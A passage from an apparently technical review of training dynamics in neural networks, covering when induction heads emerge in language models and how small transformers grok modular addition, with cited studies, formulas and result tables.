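Doubling the number of sequences in a batch (B) reduces the number of weight updates before the heads emerge (U) by about 23 per cent, and doubling the context size (C) reduces it by about 35 per cent. Each change doubles the number of tokens per update, so the heads emerge after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

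The table compares the formula's predictions with the average over three seeds. The observed values were converted from what appear to be base-10 logarithms in the paper.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
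| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula gets the order of magnitude right but misses by about a third in two of the six cases. With a batch size of 128, the miss could be due to checkpoint spacing, because the prediction and the observation both fall between 100 and 200 million tokens, with no checkpoint in between. With a context size of 2,048, the prediction is about 60 million tokens and the observation about 94 million. Checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart in that range, so spacing can't explain the difference.

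Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both numbers include the batch size and context size as factors. A fairer test fits the formula to four fifths of the models and predicts the number of updates for the rest. Those predictions explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. Even these figures may be slightly too high, since all six Pythia models have the same batch size and context size.

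For those Pythia settings, the formula predicts emergence after about 390 updates at any model size. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters), which was not used to fit the formula. Its induction score rose sharply between steps 1,200 and 2,000, at least three times later than predicted. The timing may therefore depend on size in very small models.

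The formula leaves out how repetitive the training text is. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, the emergence point did not shift significantly, but the score rose more steeply with more repetition. When only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They also generated artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. The boundary between forming and not forming heads was roughly:

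reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

This boundary doesn't seem to carry over directly to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such passages did form induction heads. This may be because repetition in real text is concentrated in certain passages, which an average doesn't show.

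### Three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports when induction heads appeared in three models with about a billion active parameters. It counts a head as an induction head if, at the second A, its weight on the right position is at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Pythia 1B had at least three such heads by about 6 billion training tokens, OLMo 1B by 23 billion, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token, by 20 billion. The OLMoE figure is an upper bound because its first published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

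The Pythia date is also imprecise. The ratio for Pythia's strongest induction head was about 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, and the study used no checkpoints in between, so the birth window is more than 5 billion tokens wide. The formula puts the start of the rise slightly before this window, at about 0.8 billion tokens. The two are compatible because a head can start to improve long before it reaches a strict threshold.

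Some heads also began to act as attention sinks between the same two checkpoints, giving most of their weight to the first token whatever the text contains. These heads and the induction heads seem to appear together in Pythia, but a finer series of checkpoints might show two separate transitions, according to the paper. That is plausible because in OLMo it took 264 billion tokens for half of all heads to become attention sinks, more than eleven times as many as it took for induction heads to appear.

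The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. In each of the three models, of all the heads in the early and final groups, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Tracking only the finished model's induction heads could therefore date the ability too late. Each model comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much the dates would vary between seeds.

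### Why there is almost no generalisation lag

Measuring a generalisation lag takes both trained and held-out examples, but the usual induction test has only held-out ones. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible sequences of 50 tokens, so a random test sequence almost certainly did not appear in training. A model that continues such a sequence correctly can't be doing it from memory, so the jump in its score is already a jump in held-out performance.

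This means that nobody has measured a lag of zero, since there is no curve for trained examples that could have risen earlier. But any lag is probably small, because Aoyama and colleagues' models went through their training text only once. They usually had not seen the text in each new batch before, so even their training loss was close to a held-out measure. 575-lab's network, by contrast, saw the same pairs at every step, so memorising them lowered its training loss immediately.

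Correct answers can still lag behind the mechanism. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate formulas for the prefix-matching score and for accuracy on repeated random sequences. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the formulas put the rise in accuracy at about 9,200 updates, roughly three times later than the rise in prefix matching. With the Pythia settings, accuracy rises only about 10 per cent later. A head may therefore attend to the right token well before the model's top prediction is correct, but both scores come from sequences the model has never seen.

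The random test shows that a model can apply the copying rule to arbitrary tokens, but not how much the model relies on that rule in ordinary text or when it starts to do so. After a second "New", for example, a model may predict "York" because the pair appeared earlier in the document or because it is common in general. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* leaves open whether its dates would be the same for natural text.

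Whether a model appears to have acquired induction also depends on which random test researchers use. In that paper's test, the pair A B appears once among random filler, followed later by a second A. By the end of training, accuracy on this test was about 4 to 5 per cent, even though the strongest Pythia head gave the right position more than 180 times the baseline weight. An exact copy of a long sequence is probably easier to continue, because each repeated token is further evidence that the next one will repeat too.

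A broader measure, used on natural text, is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. A more negative number means the model benefits more from earlier text. But a model can benefit in many ways, such as by recognising the topic, so an improvement need not come from induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues also point to work that attributes learning from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

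### Moving the window by changing the training data

Even when the heads and the ability appear at the same time, something else could be causing both. One way to test a candidate window is to change the training data in a way that should affect the mechanism and see whether the jump moves. Chen and colleagues did this with four Pythia models, which had 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

They first estimated how much each training example contributed to one chosen induction head, using an influence function:

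influence of example z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, ∇f is the gradient of the head's copying performance on repeated random sequences, and H describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. An example scores highly if training on it should push the head's weights towards better copying. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly would take far too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximated it and considered only the weights of the chosen head.

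They then retrained the models around the window in which the head formed. In one version, they ignored the gradients from the most influential examples, which for the 14-million-parameter model were 100,000 of the 1,024,000 examples in steps 1,000 to 1,999. In another, they inserted extra copies of influential examples, just before the window in the smallest model and more than halfway through it in the other three. As controls, they removed or inserted the same number of random examples.

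Removing the influential examples delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The random controls had little or no effect. Chen and colleagues plot these shifts as curves but don't report their size in steps. The runs eventually reached similar scores, so the changes affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

They give numbers for a related experiment, in which a language model extracted patterns from the most influential examples for the 14-million-parameter model and wrote programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval in all four models:

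| Parameters | Artificial examples added | Score without them | Score with them | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These gains are relative to a run with no added text, so they could come from the patterns or from adding text in general. The random controls in the main experiment make the second explanation less likely.

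Many of the most influential examples were repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings, but simple repetition explains only part of their effect. Chen and colleagues compared them with a control set that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and was similar in other respects, such as subject area. The influential examples had a larger effect than the control set.

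The jump does not seem to come from a sudden change in the data. Influential examples were spread evenly over the training steps. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later steps, the replacements also worked better than random examples. The score rose noticeably even when they ignored 95 per cent of all examples in the window. They conclude that the pressure towards induction builds steadily and produces a sharp rise once the model has been trained on enough text.

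The same changes to the data also affected the broader measure of context use on natural text, which got worse when Chen and colleagues held back the heads and better when they sped them up. This supports a causal link between the heads and the ability, but it doesn't rule out that the influential examples also taught the model other ways to use context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, so one head's score can overstate the change in the overall ability.

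### Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

Chen and colleagues compared a large group of influential examples with random ones. That is a good test of the group, but it provides little evidence about whether the scores rank smaller sets of examples correctly. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran this stricter test in *MathaMAGICal* on a different skill, two-step arithmetic. They trained their models on web text and arithmetic, including problems that multiply and then add. The 200 held-out problems reversed the order, as in "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3".

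Lee and colleagues' method, MAGIC, works backwards through every weight update in a window and estimates how removing each 512-token block of training text would change the loss on the held-out problems. To check the estimates, they removed sets of blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the method ordered the effects perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

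For the 152-million-parameter model, they tested four windows of 100 steps, starting when the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. They retrained on 48 reduced data sets per window. Median agreement was 0.86 in the window that started at 17 correct answers, as the skill was appearing, and at least 0.99 in the other three. The effects of the data may be harder to predict just as a skill appears, but all four windows come from the same run, so the lower agreement could be specific to that run.

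Short windows were essential. Over a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, nearly half of the scores overflowed (became too large for the computer to represent). After Lee and colleagues limited the size of the gradients, agreement was still only 0.17 and 0.22 with two seeds. A simpler score that used gradients from a single checkpoint had close to zero agreement even in short windows. Influence scores can therefore look reasonable and still fail to predict the effect of removing the data.

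The rankings of individual blocks also didn't carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, where correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. The types of text that mattered most were much more consistent. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since patterns from their smallest model also sped up the formation of induction heads in the larger ones. A causal test of a birth window is therefore more likely to replicate in a new run if it changes a type of text rather than particular passages.

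Lee and colleagues did this as well, starting from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems. They removed one type of arithmetic text at a time and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model ended up solving none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random text. Without simple arithmetic facts, it solved 126. But the worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model without them may have failed to learn the arithmetic, the format or both.

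## Modular addition: training accuracy first, held-out accuracy much later

Networks that learn modular addition can take much longer to generalise than to fit their training data, whereas induction heads show almost no such lag. In both of 575-lab's runs, training accuracy had passed 99 per cent by epoch 136, but held-out accuracy did not pass 90 per cent until epoch 1,637 in the modulo 53 run and epoch 10,017 in the modulo 113 run.

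### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this pattern in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the missing cells of tables for operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn such relations from the cells it was given.

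Power and colleagues' best-known plot shows division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000. They switched off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Held-out loss got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000, so the common practice of stopping when it rises would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

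The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest one that allowed generalisation. With more data, the two curves stayed closer together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the cells they had seen but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not indicate that generalisation will follow.

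### How the finished network adds

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged around a circle. Nanda and colleagues later showed that networks trained on this task add numbers by converting addition into rotation around a circle.

On a clock face with 113 hours, 40 is 40/113 of the way round and 75 is 75/113 of the way round. Turning the hand through both angles gives 115/113 of a turn, which is one full turn plus 2/113, so the hand points at 2. This matches 40 + 75 modulo 113 because a full turn doesn't change where the hand points, and subtracting 113 doesn't change the remainder.

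The network does this on several clocks at once. On a clock with frequency k, the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, so going up by one moves the hand k places. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of w·a and w·b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

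cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The last expression equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. With a single clock the margin is tiny, because the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding the scores from several clocks, since an answer close to the right one on one clock is usually far from it on another. 575-lab's modulo 113 network uses frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44. If all four counted equally, the right answer would average 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.67.

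Nanda and colleagues studied a network that used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). They found waves at these frequencies throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the unit's variation. To test whether the network uses these waves, they deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

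Other networks may add somewhat differently, since earlier work has found that separate training runs on the same task can produce different algorithms. Measures based on one network's algorithm therefore need checking before use on another.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They wrote the network's raw scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, then edited that sum in two ways.

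Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. This isolates the generalising circuit, so a low restricted loss means the circuit could answer well on its own.

Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It isolates memorisation, since a lookup table should be spread thinly over all the frequencies and deleting a few barely harms it. If excluded loss is low, the network can answer its training pairs without the circuit. If it rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network still answers those pairs correctly but increasingly depends on the circuit.

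### Three phases of training

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, these measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Circuit formation lasted about 8,000 epochs, but neither training loss nor held-out loss showed it. The weights shrank over this period, and shrank faster during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

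Held-out accuracy plausibly stays flat while a working circuit grows because the network's scores are the sum of contributions from the circuit and the memorising weights. Both favour the right answer on a training pair, but on a held-out pair the memorising weights add little more than noise, and the right answer scores highest only when the circuit's contribution is larger than that noise. Most of the circuit's growth would therefore not show in accuracy.

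Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, checked this on more runs. They computed restricted and excluded loss on the training pairs every 250 steps in 29 one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97. They lined up the runs at the step where held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent. Restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before that point on average, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it.

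Three thousand steps before the 95 per cent mark, held-out accuracy averaged 16 per cent. Restricted loss had already fallen to 2.09, compared with 4.57 for guessing uniformly among the 97 answers. Excluded loss was 4.8, so without the key frequencies the networks did slightly worse than uniform guessing even on training pairs. Performance on training pairs evidently depended heavily on the circuit while the networks still got most held-out pairs wrong.

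These results support the order that Nanda and colleagues found, but the phases overlap more than their names suggest. Mehendale and Chopra link the rise in excluded loss to the removal of memorised answers, while Nanda and colleagues place it in circuit formation. The leads are also short compared with 8,000 epochs, partly because Mehendale and Chopra looked for halfway points only in the 3,000 steps before the 95 per cent mark. Held-out accuracy had already begun to rise by the start of that window.

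### Useful features before a useful output

Restricted loss measures what the circuit contributes to the network's own output. The hidden layer could hold the necessary information even earlier, before the output weights can use it. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* tests for this with a second readout. At each checkpoint in a series, the researchers fitted new output weights to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and tested them on held-out pairs. They never installed this readout in the network, so it did not affect training.

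They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they had chosen before starting the runs. Throughout this window, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90 per cent. The second readout reached 90 per cent more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. For part of the delay, then, the network already had features good enough for addition and lacked only suitable output weights.

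The features also changed during the window. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. For comparison, even an idealised network for this task, with a simpler activation function, would reach only 0.4, because multiplying waves in a and b also produces waves that don't depend on the sum.

The training method was unusual because, apart from weight decay, every update to a layer's weights had a fixed length, however small the gradient. The weights could therefore keep moving when the loss was nearly flat. The experiment shows that a network can learn a great deal during a loss plateau, but not how often this happens with standard optimisers. In one-block transformers trained the same way, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100 per cent.

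### Following the circles one at a time

575-lab's checkpoints show how unevenly a circuit can form. 575-lab measured each frequency's share of the variation in the embedding and how cleanly the numbers lay on its circle. The table lists the four frequencies of the finished modulo 113 network. A circle counts as clean when more than 90 per cent of the signal in its plane is at the right frequency. Without any structure, the expected share is about 50 per cent.

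| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at epoch 10,017 | Final share | Clean from epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

If the 56 possible frequencies shared the variation equally, each would account for about 1.8 per cent, so only frequency 34 stood out at epoch 1,000. When held-out accuracy passed 90 per cent, the four frequencies together accounted for just 54 per cent of the variation. Their share eventually rose to 92 per cent, and nearly all of that increase came before epoch 15,000. The embedding hardly changed over the remaining 25,000 epochs.

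Some frequencies grew and then disappeared. Frequency 6 reached 2.8 per cent by epoch 9,000 but fell to 0.1 per cent by epoch 15,000. In 575-lab's earlier run with the same settings and seed, it was one of the five final frequencies. Someone watching at epoch 9,000 would have had trouble telling whether it would survive.

Restricted and excluded loss both require a list of the key frequencies. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures work well for reconstructing how a circuit formed, but using them to forecast grokking during a run is much harder. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump in held-out accuracy will come.

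Embeddings are commonly plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, which can hide the circles. 575-lab's plots of this kind look the same for the untrained, memorising and finished networks. Four circles of similar size take up eight dimensions, and the best two-dimensional view captures only 30 per cent of the variation.

### A precursor that turned out to predict little

Several researchers have looked for an internal change that occurs early enough to predict grokking. In *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, Sivasankar (2026) proposed a measure of how far a network's hidden units share one frequency. In nine configurations of modular addition, this synchronization appeared 500 to 3,000 steps before held-out accuracy rose, with an average of 1,722. Sivasankar described it as the earliest available predictor and claimed causal evidence about the delay.

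Sivasankar has since withdrawn those claims. The replacement, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), explains that the causal evidence came from changing weight decay, which never manipulated the agreement between units. The original significance test was also faulty because it compared the measure with its value on shuffled data, but shuffling left that value practically unchanged. The new version doesn't rely on any of the modular-addition results, so the figure of 1,722 steps should no longer count as evidence.

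The more general problem is that anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, so coming first is not enough to make something a good precursor. For the new version, Sivasankar trained 180 networks on nine tasks (composition in six finite groups and multiplication with three moduli). The 179 that generalised all memorised their training sets first, and on average memorisation preceded generalisation by longer than synchronisation did. If coming first were enough, reaching 100 per cent training accuracy would be a better precursor than synchronisation.

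The timing of synchronisation was also a poor predictor of when a particular run would generalise. Within a task, the rank correlation between the two dates was only 0.18. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between them varied more from seed to seed than the date of generalisation did. Adding the average gap to a run's synchronisation date would therefore give a worse forecast than always guessing the average date of generalisation.

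The replacement does contain a useful result about dating mechanisms. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is replaced by an exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. The waves that such a network might use look regular when the numbers are listed by exponent (discrete-logarithm order), but scrambled when they are listed in ordinary numerical order.

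Sivasankar took one set of activations per checkpoint, read them in both orders and recorded when the agreement between units passed a fixed threshold and stayed above it for 500 steps. The table shows how many steps before generalisation this happened, on average. A minus sign means it happened afterwards.

| Modulus | Discrete-logarithm order | Numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 | −2,311 |
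| 97 | 1,237 | −1,327 |
| 113 | 405 | −2,306 |

The averages exclude runs that never met the criterion, including 9 of the 20 runs for modulus 97 in numerical order. For each modulus, both columns use the same network and measure, but the dates differ by roughly 2,500 to 4,300 steps. In numerical order, the structure would usually seem to appear only after the network had generalised.

Part of this difference arises because even untrained networks score higher in discrete-logarithm order, so they need a smaller rise to reach the threshold. When Sivasankar required the same rise from both readings, discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 runs for every modulus.

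It isn't clear how important the measured structure is to the computation. In one earlier run on modular addition, removing the layer that Sivasankar measured lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whereas removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. He did not repeat this test on the new tasks.

### Early warnings and false alarms

An early warning of grokking, like Xu's detector, needs testing on networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tested several signals this way, all of which can be computed without held-out examples. For each signal, they computed the mean and standard deviation over an initial stretch of training and raised an alarm when the signal later rose more than three standard deviations above that mean.

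One candidate was a Fourier measure of how close each unit is to responding to a single frequency:

Fourier measure = the average over units of Σ ŵ(f)⁴

Here ŵ(f) is the strength of frequency f in a unit's weights, scaled so that the squares sum to 1. The measure is 1/2 for a unit tuned to one frequency, because each wave counts twice in this sum (as f and as p − f). It is about 0.02 to 0.03 for weights with no structure.

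The signals were tested on two kinds of network trained on addition modulo 97. The first was an MLP with a single hidden layer, trained with 15 seeds. Five more MLPs were trained as controls on randomly shuffled answers, where there was no rule to find. The second was a one-layer transformer. Fourteen of its runs generalised, and seven memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within 25,000 steps.

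| Network | Signal | Initial stretch (steps) | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Fourier measure | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| MLP | Fourier measure | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| MLP | Gradient size | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| MLP | Gradient size | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| MLP | Gradient size | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
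| Transformer | Fourier measure | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer | Fourier measure | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |

The Fourier measure gave an early alarm in every network that generalised, but it also gave an alarm in every network that didn't. In the MLP, how early the alarm came depended almost entirely on the chosen stretch, because the measure was rising steadily and crossed the threshold as soon as the stretch ended. With a stretch of 2,500 or 5,000 steps, the alarm came thousands of steps before the MLP had memorised its training pairs, which took about 9,100 steps.

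The false alarms in the transformers are harder to interpret than those in the shuffled-answer MLPs, which were clearly false. Four of the seven transformer control runs finished with held-out accuracy between 8 and 13 per cent, well above the 1 per cent expected by chance, and might have generalised with more training. In those runs, the alarm may have detected useful structure forming without helping to predict when it would be complete.

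Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, initial stretch and threshold on the MLP. Only one, gradient size with an initial stretch of 5,000 steps, gave an early alarm in all 15 runs with no false alarms. They treat this result as exploratory because they tried so many combinations. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence because there were only five controls. The same signal failed with both a shorter and a longer stretch.

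Even this alarm was not very early. The MLPs typically reached 95 per cent held-out accuracy around step 12,500, so a lead of 2,500 steps puts the alarm at about step 10,000, when held-out accuracy already averaged 37 per cent. The signal detected a jump that was well under way instead of forecasting it, though it could still be useful to someone with no held-out examples.

Other internal changes come too late to give warning. Mehendale and Chopra also tracked effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. In the transformers, the effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent.

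### Which jump is the birth of addition?

The rise in held-out accuracy is the better marker of when a network learned addition, because training accuracy also rises when a network only memorises individual answers. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs reached 90 per cent training accuracy on shuffled answers, and Power and colleagues' networks memorised operations without ever learning the rule. The birth of addition is therefore best dated to around epoch 10,017 in the modulo 113 run and around epoch 1,637 in the modulo 53 run.

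Held-out accuracy, known for its sudden jump, also rises more slowly than training accuracy. All of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers fitted their training pairs within 250 steps. In the 29 that generalised, average held-out accuracy took about 3,000 steps to go from 16 to 97 per cent. The jump looks abrupt only because it follows a long flat stretch.

The earlier date, epoch 136, is still the right one for a system that will only ever be given the pairs it trained on, since it makes no difference to the user whether the system adds or looks up the answers.

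Neither accuracy jump marks when the mechanism formed. In 575-lab's modulo 113 run, frequency 34 began to strengthen around epoch 100, just before training accuracy passed 99 per cent, and the embedding did not settle until about epoch 15,000. Anyone studying or trying to interrupt the circuit's formation has to consider that whole interval, and for most of the interval's first 10,000 epochs the network would have failed an addition test on held-out examples.

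## What sets the length of the delay in modular addition

575-lab's modulo 113 network took 9,881 steps to go from fitting its training pairs to answering 90 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly, while the modulo 53 network took 1,544. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the best-known explanation of such delays in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*. They argue that the network slowly replaces one way of getting its training pairs right with another that needs smaller weights.

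### Two circuits that give the same answers

A network can store the answer to each training pair, or it can calculate the answer with a circuit that works for every pair. It learns to store answers quickly and builds the general circuit slowly. Once it has some of each, both raise the score of the right answer on a training pair. In Sivasankar's summary of the argument, the general circuit is more efficient because it needs a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) for the same score.

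Suppose a network has 5,000 training pairs, and raising the right answers' scores by 10 takes squared weights totalling 100 if the network stores the answers, but only 40 if it calculates them. Weight decay shrinks both sets of weights. The network can keep its training loss low with smaller weights by relying more on the circuit that calculates answers, so over many steps this circuit replaces the stored answers. Held-out accuracy stays low until late in this process because the stored answers add noise on pairs the network hasn't seen.

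The argument also implies a critical training-set size. The weight-decay penalty for storing answers grows with every extra pair, while the penalty for the circuit stays the same. In the invented example, storage adds 0.02 per pair, so the circuit has the smaller penalty only above 2,000 pairs. With fewer pairs, weight decay favours memorising, and more training shouldn't lead to generalisation. With slightly more than 2,000, the circuit has only a small advantage, so the delay should be long.

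This fits the results of Power and colleagues, who saw long delays when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalise. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappeared, and training and held-out loss fell sharply together.

### The simplest delay law

A rough formula for the delay follows if the memorising weights feel nothing but weight decay. Let W be their norm when the network has just memorised its training pairs, and let τ be the norm at which they stop interfering with held-out answers. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. After n steps they reach τ:

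W × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ = τ

n = ln(W/τ) / −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ ln(W/τ) / (ηλ)

With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a tenfold fall in the norm, the delay is about 2,300 steps. Halving λ doubles the delay to about 4,600. A hundredfold fall at λ = 1 also takes about 4,600 steps, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the fall.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- The training loss no longer acts on the memorising weights. In practice, it keeps them from shrinking for as long as they still help with the training pairs.
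- The general circuit is already complete when the countdown starts.
- Each weight belongs either to the stored answers or to the circuit.
- W and τ do not depend on η or λ. A network trained with strong decay from the start may memorise with smaller weights, which would change W.
- The optimiser applies weight decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does. AdamW is the optimiser in most of the experiments below.

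575-lab's modulo 113 run suggests that at least one of these assumptions is badly wrong. Its weights shrink by about 0.1 per cent per step, so over a delay of 9,881 steps the memorising weights would have become almost 20,000 times smaller, which is hard to believe. More likely, the circuit was still forming for much of the delay, as it was in Nanda and colleagues' network.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a more general version. They prove that the delay is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, divided by the rate at which the weights contract. The ratio is the whole network's squared norm when it has memorised over its squared norm after it has generalised. The result holds only up to constant factors, so it predicts how the delay changes with the settings but not how many steps it lasts. The proof also treats the network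 as approximately linear in its weights. By the paper's estimate, this nominally requires a width far above 2,000, but the networks were 128 wide.

Truong and colleagues tested the law on 293 runs. Inverse proportionality explained 97 per cent of the variation in delay when they changed weight decay and 92 per cent when they changed the learning rate. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were wrong by 35 per cent on average over 60 seeds. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser, failed to grok at settings where those trained with AdamW reliably did.

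### What happens when weight decay changes

Complete runs with different weight decay are hard to compare because weight decay also affects how the network memorises. Sivasankar avoided this problem by training a two-layer transformer to a chosen checkpoint, then continuing it in several branches that differed only in weight decay, λ. The table gives the number of steps from the checkpoint until held-out accuracy reached 95 per cent, and the constant C in the best fit to delay = C/λ.

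| | Modulus 53 | Modulus 97 | Modulus 131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the fork | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay with λ = 1 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| Delay with λ = 2 | 2,800 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Delay with λ = 3 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Delay with λ = 5 | 1,400 | 1,000 | Never generalised |
| C | 5,150 | 3,000 | 1,767 |
| R² | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains. The fits for moduli 97 and 131 have a high R², but each uses only the three branches with λ up to 3. For modulus 97, λ = 4 and λ = 5 both gave a delay of 1,000 steps, and including them lowers R² to 0.81. Those two branches became unstable after generalising, and a branch with λ = 10 became unstable before it could generalise. Checkpoints in the original modulus 97 experiment were 500 steps apart, so a recorded delay of 1,000 steps could be anything above 500. Every entry in the table comes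 from one seed.

This experiment comes from the first version of Sivasankar's paper, and he no longer relies on it. He has not rechecked the timing law, and he says a reader found numerical inconsistencies in some of the analyses he left out of the replacement version.

Even taken at face value, the results don't show that the circuit was complete at the fork and only the stored answers remained to be removed. At step 1,000 of the modulus 97 run, it still took four frequencies to account for 90 per cent of the variation in a typical unit of the layer Sivasankar tracked. In the λ = 1 branch, this number fell to one at step 2,500. The λ = 3 branch had generalised by step 2,000, so stronger decay probably also helped the circuit form faster.

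*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) covers weaker weight decay in networks that learned addition and multiplication together. The table shows when held-out accuracy on addition reached 90 per cent, averaged over three seeds. If this time were inversely proportional to λ, the last column would be constant.

| λ | Steps | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
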